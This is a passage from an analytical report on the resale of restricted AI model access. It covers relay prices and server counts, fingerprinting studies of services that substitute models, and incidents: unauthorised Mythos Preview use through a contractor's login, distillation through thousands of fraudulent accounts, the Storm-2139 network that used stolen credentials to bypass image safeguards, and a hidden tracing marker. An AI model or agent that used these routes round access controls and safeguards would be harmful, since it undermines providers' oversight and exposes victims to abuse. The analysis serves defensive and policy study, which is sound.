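Any rule strict enough to limit resale also excludes some people who would have used the model well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the result as a new centre of power, in which two AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios added that selective access lets the companies earn money from their most dangerous capabilities while withholding those capabilities from the public. Forrester's analysis of the June release added that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of the safeguards, without real public governance, and that the price widens the gap between rich and poor security teams.

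OpenAI shares part of this concern. In April it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its answer is to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate the decisions over time, so that small teams can qualify as well as large ones. Automation reduces favouritism, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria. It does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it was tightening access for "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*.

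Anthropic defends its order of access by saying that it gives defenders time: Project Glasswing was meant to let the organisations behind critical software repair flaws before attackers had similar models. To account for resale, its eligibility rules also cover the risk that someone could divert the capabilities an applicant receives or compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they concern an applicant's circumstances more than its conduct, and an honest firm can do little about the risks that come from the country it is based in.

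The complaint is strongest when applicants cannot find out why they were refused. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its rules that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and it now lets applicants reapply after seven days. An engineer wrongly refused by either company still has work to do, and may know a colleague with an approved account they could use.

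## Measurements of the market in resold model access

Much of the trade in ordinary paid accounts takes place in public, so outsiders can observe it, though they cannot see who is using an account in a verified tier. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and two co-authors, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models. Such sellers advertise on public websites, take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

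During 2026, researchers and security companies recorded prices in the market for resold model access, counted its servers and tested what buyers received. Almost all of this work covers access that anyone in a supported country could buy directly. The findings may not apply to verified tiers, where credentials are scarcer and their holders have more to lose.

### What resold access costs

Providers charge for model use by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a login token. Relays usually set their prices in yuan per dollar's worth of tokens at the provider's list price.

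Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reported in May that Chinese developers could use Anthropic's Claude models for as little as 10 percent of the official price. The usual rate was one yuan (about 14 cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens, a discount of about 86 percent. Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations and did not publish a sample of prices, so her figures show what buyers commonly saw but not how prices varied across the market.

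Matt Lenhard, a software engineer, tracked prices more systematically. His *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) ranks 49 relays by median discount from the list price. The discount was 97.8 percent at the cheapest relay and 94.1 percent at the tenth cheapest, so the top ten charged between 2 and 6 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens. Lenhard does not explain how he collected the prices or which models each median covers. He also has a business in this field, which gives him an interest in the problem looking large.

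One of his figures is wrong as printed. He describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, and says each dollar spent bought $0.13 of usage, which would be almost eight times the official price. The 0.13 is almost certainly the price in yuan of one dollar of credit, since 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.1275. The package cost about $61, so each dollar spent bought about $55 of credit. That is a discount of about 98 percent, which is close to the top of his ranking.

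Other sellers charge more. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who resell credit that startups received but did not use, at 30 to 80 percent below face value. Okta examined a service that advertised in English and charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price, depending on the model.

| Source | What was on sale | Price of a dollar's worth of official use |
|---|---|---|
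| Qian, May | Claude through relays | usually about 14 cents, sometimes 10 or less |
| Lenhard, June | the ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2 to 6 cents |
| Lenhard, June | one package of Anthropic credit | about 2 cents |
| Okta, July | Claude through one English-language service | 5 to 15 cents |
| Lenhard, August | unused credit on a marketplace | 20 to 70 cents |

Qian reported a typical price, while Lenhard published the largest discounts he had found, so the table does not show that prices fell between May and June.

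### What a low price indicates

A developer in China cannot buy access to Claude from Anthropic, and might be willing to pay more than the official rate. If accounts were hard to resell, relays could charge that premium. Instead they compete at deep discounts, which suggests that they have plenty of accounts and can cheaply replace the ones that providers cancel. The cheapest relay's total supply cost would have to be about 2 percent of the list price or less.

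This reasoning assumes that the operator delivers what it advertises and earns nothing else from its customers. Qian gives reasons to doubt both. An operator can pass requests to a cheaper model than the customer chose, or charge for more tokens than the customer needed. It can also keep the prompts and answers that pass through its servers, which are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said these records are the real source of profit. Qian could not verify whether operators systematically sell these records, or to whom.

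Model substitution and inflated token counts can greatly raise the true price. Suppose a relay charges $10 for use that would officially cost $100, but sends only half of the requests to the advertised model. The buyer receives $50 worth of that model, so the real discount is 80 percent instead of 90. If the relay also bills two tokens for every one used, the buyer receives $25 worth, and the discount is 60 percent.

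Even 60 percent would be a substantial discount, and the low prices are good evidence that ordinary access is easy to resell. They are weaker evidence about sellers' risks, which matter for deterrence, because the same relay may use accounts from people who risk losing their own access and from people who have little to lose because they signed up under false names.

None of these studies measures how much of the supply comes from each kind of seller. Qian found it difficult to establish how much came from fraud, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, a news report on her essay, lists stolen credentials first among the reasons for the low prices. A provider that wants to rely on tracing needs to know the share that comes from fraud, because a trace is most useful when it leads to a real person who agreed to the sale.

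### Counting servers and counting users

Team Cymru, a security company, searched the internet for relays serving users in China and produced the largest number in this field. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000. The increase may reflect further searching more than growth in the market. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them, so a model provider could not exclude most relays by blocking a few hosting companies.

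The number of servers does not indicate the number of users, because one operator can run hundreds of servers for the same customers and one server can forward requests from thousands of people. Some of the servers may not belong to resellers. Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies typically run this kind of server internally to avoid paying twice for the same query.

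Team Cymru also examined the traffic of one cluster in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. Multiplying this ratio by all 80,000 relays would not give a reliable estimate of total users, because the cluster was not a random sample and addresses do not correspond to individual people. An office may share one address, and one phone may use several in a week.

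The amount of traffic is another reason not to treat each address as one person. The addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes in total, or roughly 3.5 gigabytes each on average, which is as much plain text as several thousand novels. Some of them probably belonged to automated programs, businesses or other resellers.

Seventeen relays sent their traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but could not read the prompts or answers. The pattern could also come from ordinary programming, because coding tools often send long files with a question and get back a few lines.

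The scan may have missed much of the market. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two programs, whereas almost every relay Lenhard had examined ran one of two other programs. The two studies may therefore have covered largely separate groups of sellers.

Okta came closer to counting customers, because two operators had mistakenly left status pages open to the public. One page listed 881 users, of whom 872 were "active". That share, 99 percent, is unusually high, so "active" may only mean that nobody had closed the account. The other service had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta found these services among more than half a dozen that sellers advertised on underground forums and messaging apps. It considers the Chinese-language sellers more numerous and much larger, so the two services are weak evidence of the size of the average relay.

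Payments are another partial measure. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies launched new models. This suggests that buyers want the newest models quickly, though Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledges that its data cannot confirm the cause. The data also exclude customers who paid through ordinary Chinese payment apps.

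Estimates of the market's value are guesses. Lenhard estimates that the sites and forums he looked at offered "tens of millions", presumably of dollars, in unused credit. This total is based on listings, so it may include credit that nobody will ever buy. One broker told him that an account could supply $100,000 of use a day, but he did not test the claim. Several statements about profits in his June article come from a single anonymous forum user.

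### Whether buyers receive the model they paid for

A relay's customers see an answer but not which model produced it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested whether unofficial services supply the models they advertise.

One research team found unofficial services through the published code of academic papers. Among papers from two conferences in 2024, the team identified 92 projects that called a language model over the internet. Of these, 21, or 23 percent, used at least one unofficial service. This is one of the few figures on the market with a known denominator, though it describes only AI researchers who publish their code. By searching other public code for the services' addresses, the team identified a total of 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity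 ran 15 of the services. Four services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services in depth, although Qian's essay describes the study as an audit of all 17. They chose the three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service, a total of 24 combinations of service and model.

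The main method was fingerprinting. The tester sends a fixed set of questions to many known models and stores a numerical summary of each one's replies. The tester then sends the same questions to the service and finds the known model whose replies are closest. If that is not the advertised model, the service fails. The service's replies can also be closest to the advertised model but still unusually far from it, which suggests that the model or its settings differ in some way.

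Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, or 46 percent. Another three, or 12.5 percent, matched the advertised model at a large distance. The failures were of several kinds:

| Closest match to the replies | Combinations (of 24) |
|---|---|
| The advertised model, at a normal distance | 10 |
| The advertised model, at a large distance | 3 |
| A newer or more expensive model than advertised | 4 |
| Another version of the advertised model | 1 |
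| A weaker model, or one that does not reason before answering | 6 |

In four of the 11 failures, the customer seems to have received a newer or more expensive model than the one advertised. An operator with a mixed supply of accounts might do this for convenience. Six of the 24 fit the usual picture of fraud, in which the customer pays for a strong model and gets a weak one.

Errors in the test are unlikely to explain the result. The team set up six services, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. A second test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source, found a difference from the official model in 40 of 66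 comparisons, but it cannot identify the substitute model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official fingerprint through all three services, but it scored about 37 percent on a medical exam through each of them, compared with about 84 percent through official access. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of a small, openly available model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Such a narrow gap is hard to explain if the small model answered every question. The services may have switched between models, or the fingerprints may be wrong.

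Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and how far its accuracy fell below the official model's. They concluded that this "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from 24 combinations from three sellers. The data give buyers no reason to trust a high price, but a larger sample might show some relationship.

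The study also predates most of the price data from 2026 and did not test any Claude model, so its failure rate should not be applied to the relays that Qian and Lenhard describe, which mostly sell Claude. It does show that sellers in this market can supply something other than what they advertise, and that customers may keep using the service.

### Advertisements for restricted models

An advertisement for access to a cybersecurity model that a provider reserves for a verified tier does not prove that anyone sold restricted access. The seller may have a verified account, but may also have only an ordinary one or be running an openly available model under another name, and the advertisement looks the same in each case.

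Fingerprinting would do little to help the buyer, because it needs replies from the genuine model for comparison, and only the provider and its approved customers can obtain them. The buyer could instead check how often the model refuses. In OpenAI's tests, the general model carried out almost none of the advanced requests and the restricted one nearly all of them, so a buyer would soon catch a seller who offered the general model under the restricted one's name. But an openly available model altered to refuse nothing would pass this check, even if its answers were much worse.

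Underground advertisements are unreliable in other ways. The security company Sophos saw two newcomers offer access to well-known AI models on criminal forums. Other users quickly showed interest and endorsed them, although neither seller had a track record there. Flare, another security company, analysed hundreds of posts from fraud forums. According to a summary on Fixed Intel, some sellers claimed to remove the platform's usual limits, which could equally mean safeguards or a cap on the number of messages. Okta dealt with a seller who falsely promised that a trial account for an AI video service would turn into a paid membership.

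The provider can better test an advertisement, because it can search the logs of its verified accounts for a test request that an investigator sent through the seller. A match would prove that the seller can reach the restricted model. If the provider has kept the relevant logs and finds no match, that would suggest the seller is offering something else.

A lack of advertisements would not prove that nobody resells restricted access. An engineer who lends an approved account to a colleague does not need to advertise, and neither does a seller who already has a buyer.

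### The missing measurement of verified accounts

No public study measures the resale of accounts in the verified tiers. Nobody has published a typical price, a count of sellers or an estimate of the share of verified accounts that outsiders use.

The closest evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of extraction (collecting a model's answers to train another model). This is mildly reassuring because Anthropic restricts the Mythos models most tightly, but few people had access to them, and only for the last few months of the period. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable or new and could only report misuse it had noticed, so a verified customer who quietly lent out an account might not appear.

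In April 2026 Anthropic began to require a government photo ID and a live selfie from some users. The following month, Qian found relays still selling Claude at a deep discount. This is weak evidence that identity checks fail to prevent resale, since Anthropic applied them selectively and relays could keep using accounts that had never faced one. Qian also describes recruiters who pay people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person. She does not give a price for an AI account obtained this way. Her nearest comparison is an earlier black market where iris scans taken for a different identity system sold for less than $30 each.

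A recruit with a genuine passport might pass an identity check but still lack an approved employer, a record of security work or a place on a testing firm's team. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for some of these in their more restricted tiers, which makes suitable accounts harder to find, but the price data don't show how much harder.

Demand also differs. Qian's buyers include students, professors, hobbyists and software companies that want a good coding model at a low price. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read Lenhard's findings as describing a mostly Chinese market driven by cheap tokens and regional bans. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accuses Chinese AI companies of using relays for extraction campaigns. Most of these customers need a steady supply of tokens and would have little use for a model that refuses fewer security requests.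 Someone planning an attack might need only a few answers and would care much less about the price of each.

The price of a resold verified account would therefore be more informative than another count of relays. If verified accounts sold for little more than ordinary ones, the additional checks would be doing little to limit resale. A much higher price would suggest that the checks make accounts scarce, but it would also increase the payoff for selling one. Before interpreting either price, a researcher would have to confirm that the account could reach the restricted model.

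## Incident reports: access that escaped and attempts to trace it

There are no measurements of resale in the verified tiers, so evidence about how restricted access escapes must come from individual incidents. Three are publicly documented in detail: outsiders used a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners, Chinese AI companies allegedly copied Claude's abilities through thousands of false accounts, and a criminal network resold access to stolen accounts. In a fourth case, Anthropic hid a marker in its software to detect resellers, and an outside developer found it.

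### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's employee

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to search overnight for flaws that let an intruder run programs on someone else's computer, and by morning they had complete, working attacks.

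A few members of a private online forum began using the model the same day. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The forum's members gather information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in through this person's credentials, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes the employee's access as only one of several means.

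This incident is closest to key sharing by a complicit holder, one of the four routes to an unauthorised user. But the reports don't establish whether the employee handed over a login or lent use by sending requests for the others. Nor is it clear whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos at all. If it did not, a correctly enforced policy would have stopped the group even with a borrowed login. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the contractor.

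The group had had access for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, and still had it then, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so someone with access had chosen to reveal it. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the group from the press. A group that did not reveal its access might have kept it longer.

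Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, and the group reportedly described its motive as curiosity. Outsiders cannot check either claim, but Anthropic could if it kept the relevant prompts and answers.

Anthropic traced the access to the systems of one outside contractor. It had no evidence that the activity had spread further or affected its own core systems. That was an early finding, and Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the full scope as still unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the public doesn't know which contractor was involved, when the access ended or whether the employee faced any consequences.

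David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. With thousands of users, a programme can be likely to leak even if almost everyone in it is honest. If 2,000 people can use a model, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. This leak came through a contractor, so a provider also has to count the people who work for its suppliers.

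Lindner also said China must already have breached the model. He inferred this from how easily a group of hobbyists had got in, and offered no direct evidence.

### False accounts traced to three companies

The second case concerns ordinary access to Claude, which Anthropic does not sell commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting round this restriction. They had allegedly exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

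Their alleged purpose was distillation, training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when a competitor distils a model without permission, and argues that the resulting model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The accused companies combined two of the four routes, using fraudulent accounts that commercial relays ran for customers. One relay network managed more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Looking up an account would have revealed only a false name, and the account might have had several users at once, because the network also carried requests from unrelated customers.

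Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the relays with "high confidence". Much of its evidence came from request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from the prompt text.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | metadata that led to individual researchers at the company |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
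| MiniMax | over 13 million | metadata and technical infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses. For some campaigns, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

If the findings are right, a provider can sometimes trace requests through a relay to the organisation that bought them, and even to individual people. Metadata that points to a particular researcher is hard to explain innocently, but a match with a product schedule could be a coincidence and is useful only as supporting evidence. Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the researchers' names, so outsiders cannot check whether the metadata matches them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the announcement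 to argue for export controls on computer chips. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic did not say when the campaigns began. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

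The scale of the campaigns made them easier to find. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The request looks harmless by itself, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A person who borrows a verified account to get one working attack would leave no pattern like this.

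In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned no lawsuit or other penalty against the three companies. It described new detection tools, work to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation, and the sharing of evidence with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited" for setting up fraudulent accounts. Providers now grant special access for security research, among other purposes. Anthropic did not say how many false accounts came through each pathway or what extra capabilities they had, but some applicants had evidently posed as people who deserved favourable treatment.

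OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, according to Lawfare, and Google cited one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The dispute matters for enforcement because Anthropic alleged breaches of its own terms of service and regional restrictions. A provider can close an account for such breaches, but it may need a stronger legal claim to punish a company abroad.

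### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

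In their joint advisory, published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The six are Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies in Anthropic's February announcement. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies date the first campaign, by DeepSeek, to late 2024 at the latest. If they are right, it began more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, although Anthropic may have known about it earlier.

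The advisory also lists key sharing among the access routes in this case. The companies reportedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun used pools of employee accounts. The employees and their employer wanted the same thing, so no colleague had a reason to report the sharing.

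On attribution, the agencies mostly list which models each company copied and which skills it wanted, with much less about what links the requests to the company. Some details, including MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's announcement. The agencies may therefore have relied partly on Anthropic's evidence, so their agreement with Anthropic can't be treated as fully independent confirmation.

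Some entries on the lists are also hard to explain. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But three of those models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or a longer period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody needs a false account to use because OpenAI lets anyone download it. These problems are a reason not to treat every entry as established, though they do not refute the main accusation.

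The Chinese government's role is also uncertain. The agencies think it was likely aware of the campaigns, but as SecureWorld points out, they present no direct evidence that it directed them. According to The Next Web, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral technique.

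The agencies allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic had publicly named Moonshot four months before that release. If the allegation is correct, being traced and named did not stop the company.

The agencies recommend three measures to American AI companies:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. This includes comparing how much an account uses with what its subscription would suggest, and noticing new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.
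- Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less to them. A model might reason less deeply, reach a correct answer by a different path or vary its style.
- Share evidence among model developers, cloud companies and the services that pass requests between them, since each sees only part of a campaign.

The third measure, information sharing between companies, addresses the difficulty of tracing access through a relay, where one company sees the buyer and another sees the account. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not specify who would organise the sharing or how the law would protect companies that take part. The companies would also have to share information about customers they are competing for.

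### Storm-2139: from stolen credentials to named people

Microsoft took its case further than Anthropic took its own, naming people in court. The case involved AI services that included the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its customers. The restrictions were ordinary. Users needed a customer's credentials, and safeguards blocked certain sexual images.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 stole access to AI services by collecting customers' credentials exposed in public sources. They altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Some members created the tools for this, and others modified and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price. The account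 holders may have been careless, but nothing suggests that they agreed to the resale.

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit investigated the thefts, but its announcement does not give the date of the first one, so it is unclear how long the operation lasted. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, and unsealed the case in January 2025.

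Members of the network began to speculate about who the defendants were, and some blamed one another. Others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers and accused other people. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft amended its lawsuit to identify them, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*. It had also located one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil suit and do not establish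 guilt.

Microsoft could not have identified the four people from its logs alone, because a stolen key leads to the customer it was stolen from rather than to the seller, as in Boneh and colleagues' example of a pirate who hacks someone else's player. Microsoft also monitored the network's communication channels and obtained a court order, and its action prompted informants to come forward. It does not explain how much each of these contributed to the identifications.

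Microsoft wrote that such measures can "create a powerful deterrent impact" among a network's members. The messages it published show that some members were worried, but not whether anyone stopped selling access or whether other sellers took over their customers. The response also required a lawsuit, a team of investigators and cross-border co-operation, which a provider could hardly repeat for each of several thousand accounts.

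### A hidden marker in Claude Code

In the fourth case, the public learned about a tracing method but not about any reseller caught with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on a user's own computer and sends requests to Claude. In March 2026 Anthropic began adding a hidden marker to some of those requests. An independent developer known as Thereallo found the marker in June while examining the software, and Anthropic withdrew it in July.

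Anthropic again wanted to restrict access by unauthorised resellers and companies that distil its models, mainly where access was lent through relays. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer called the tracker "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent account abuse by resellers and protect against distillation.

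Malwarebytes, a security company, suggests that Anthropic may have added the marker in response to distillation by Chinese companies. This fits the dates, since Anthropic had published its accusations only a few weeks before the experiment began. Malwarebytes also suggests that the marker may have been prompted by the US government's decision on 12 June to bar foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, but that decision came three months after the experiment began, so it cannot have been the cause.

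Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the experiment by 7 July, when Malwarebytes wrote about it. It had not disclosed how many resellers the marker helped to find, how many ordinary users it affected or what happened to the information. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether the experiment worked. Alibaba banned Claude Code over the experiment, but the ban is weak evidence of how ordinary customers felt, because two months later the US agencies listed Alibaba among the companies they accused of distilling Claude.

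### Tracing people without telling them

The privacy objection does not depend on how much information the marker carried. Programmers give Claude Code access to their files and let it run commands. Malwarebytes argues that these users accept bugs and perhaps some reporting of usage data, but not a hidden channel back to Anthropic. A user who discovers one hidden channel has reason to wonder whether there are others. Malwarebytes sells privacy software, so it benefits from this concern, but the concern is reasonable.

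Anthropic's best defence is that resellers would adapt to a tracing method if they knew about it. The US agencies make the same argument when they advise AI companies to alter answers secretly, since a suspected distiller who learned about the change could look for another way in. But the agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

The argument is weaker for customers the company suspects by mistake. The Next Web objects that every false alarm means "an ordinary customer being fed worse answers", and that the customer has no way to find out. eSecurity Planet adds that large businesses can generate some of the same signals as distillers, so a high volume of requests alone does not prove abuse.

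Even an accurate detector could wrongly flag many ordinary customers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so about nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the behaviour is rare. Most of the innocent customers could clear up the mistake if the provider asked them to verify themselves. But if it secretly gave them worse answers, a security engineer might overlook a flaw and never learn why.

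Tracing is also fragile when it depends on keeping the method secret. A traitor tracing scheme still works if the pirate knows the method, because its protection depends only on secret keys. A hidden marker can lose much of its value as soon as someone finds it. Anthropic distributed this one to every user of the software, and the experiment ended because one developer found it.

A provider could instead disclose that it traces resale and what information it collects, without publishing the details of its method. Some resellers would become more careful. But disclosure may also deter resale, which a secret experiment cannot do because sellers don't know about it.

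The case for secrecy is weaker still in a verified tier. Applicants already accept monitoring as a condition of access, and Anthropic's rules for its cybersecurity programme openly provide for human review of flagged requests. A customer who has agreed to this has little reason to object if the provider looks for signs of sharing. That agreement would not justify collecting unrelated information from her computer or secretly giving her worse answers than she paid for.

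### How long detection took and where the traces ended

The table compares what is publicly known about the four cases.

| Case | Time until discovery or disclosure | Who brought it to light | Where the public trace ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | two weeks, with access still working | Bloomberg, using evidence from someone with access | an organisation: one contractor, not named |
| Distillation campaigns | over a year for DeepSeek, by the agencies' dating; MiniMax caught in progress | Anthropic, then three US agencies | organisations: six named companies, with some unnamed researchers at DeepSeek |
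| Storm-2139 | unknown; about two months from the lawsuit to the names | Microsoft | people: four named and two withheld |
| Claude Code marker | about three months until the marker was found | an outside developer | no published result |

These times measure different things, so they can't be averaged into a typical time to detection. For Mythos Preview and DeepSeek, they run from the first known use to publication, and the company may have noticed earlier. For Storm-2139, only the time from the lawsuit to the naming of defendants is known. For Claude Code, the table gives how long an outsider took to find the tracer.

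The incidents show that traces can stop at different points for different reasons. Microsoft identified individuals by combining its records with a court's powers and what the network's members revealed about one another. Anthropic says it also identified individuals at DeepSeek, but it published only their employer's name. In the Mythos case, identifying a person should have been comparatively easy, since the suspected source had a job and a contractor's login. No name is public, but Anthropic may have found one.

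Naming someone also had different consequences in each case. The members of Storm-2139 began to accuse one another soon after Microsoft seized their website. Moonshot, a company outside the United States with a strong commercial interest in American models, allegedly continued for months after Anthropic named it. A verified security engineer has more to lose than either, including her access and perhaps her job. We can't tell from the four cases how such a person would react, because none involves a verified customer known to have sold access. The contractor's employee comes closest, but no report mentions any payment.

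Incident reports leave out undetected cases, and the reported ones were unusually easy to notice. The distillers sent millions of requests. The customers whose credentials Storm-2139 stole had good reason to report the misuse if they noticed it. Someone showed the Mythos access to a reporter. A security engineer who occasionally uses their own access to ask a question for a friend would create none of this evidence.

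The same bias makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 people lend out their access on the same day, and their providers discover half within a month and the other half after two years. A researcher who collects the known cases after six months will find only the 50 discovered within a month, and may conclude that providers catch sharing quickly.

A provider could estimate how many cases of shared access it misses by arranging some itself. It could ask 20 trusted customers to lend their access to approved testers, without telling the staff who monitor accounts. If the staff noticed 3 of the 20 and found 6 real cases over the same period, the provider would estimate that there were about 40 real cases in total. That estimate would be too low if people hiding real sharing were harder to catch than the volunteers.

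## The record of pay television, video discs and streaming

AI companies have run verified tiers for less than a year, too short a time to show whether tracing and cancelling accounts can keep resale down. Pay television companies, film studios and Netflix have dealt with shared access for much longer. The sharing they faced was far more common than the resale of access to a restricted AI model is likely to be, and far less dangerous.

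### From copied cards to shared cards

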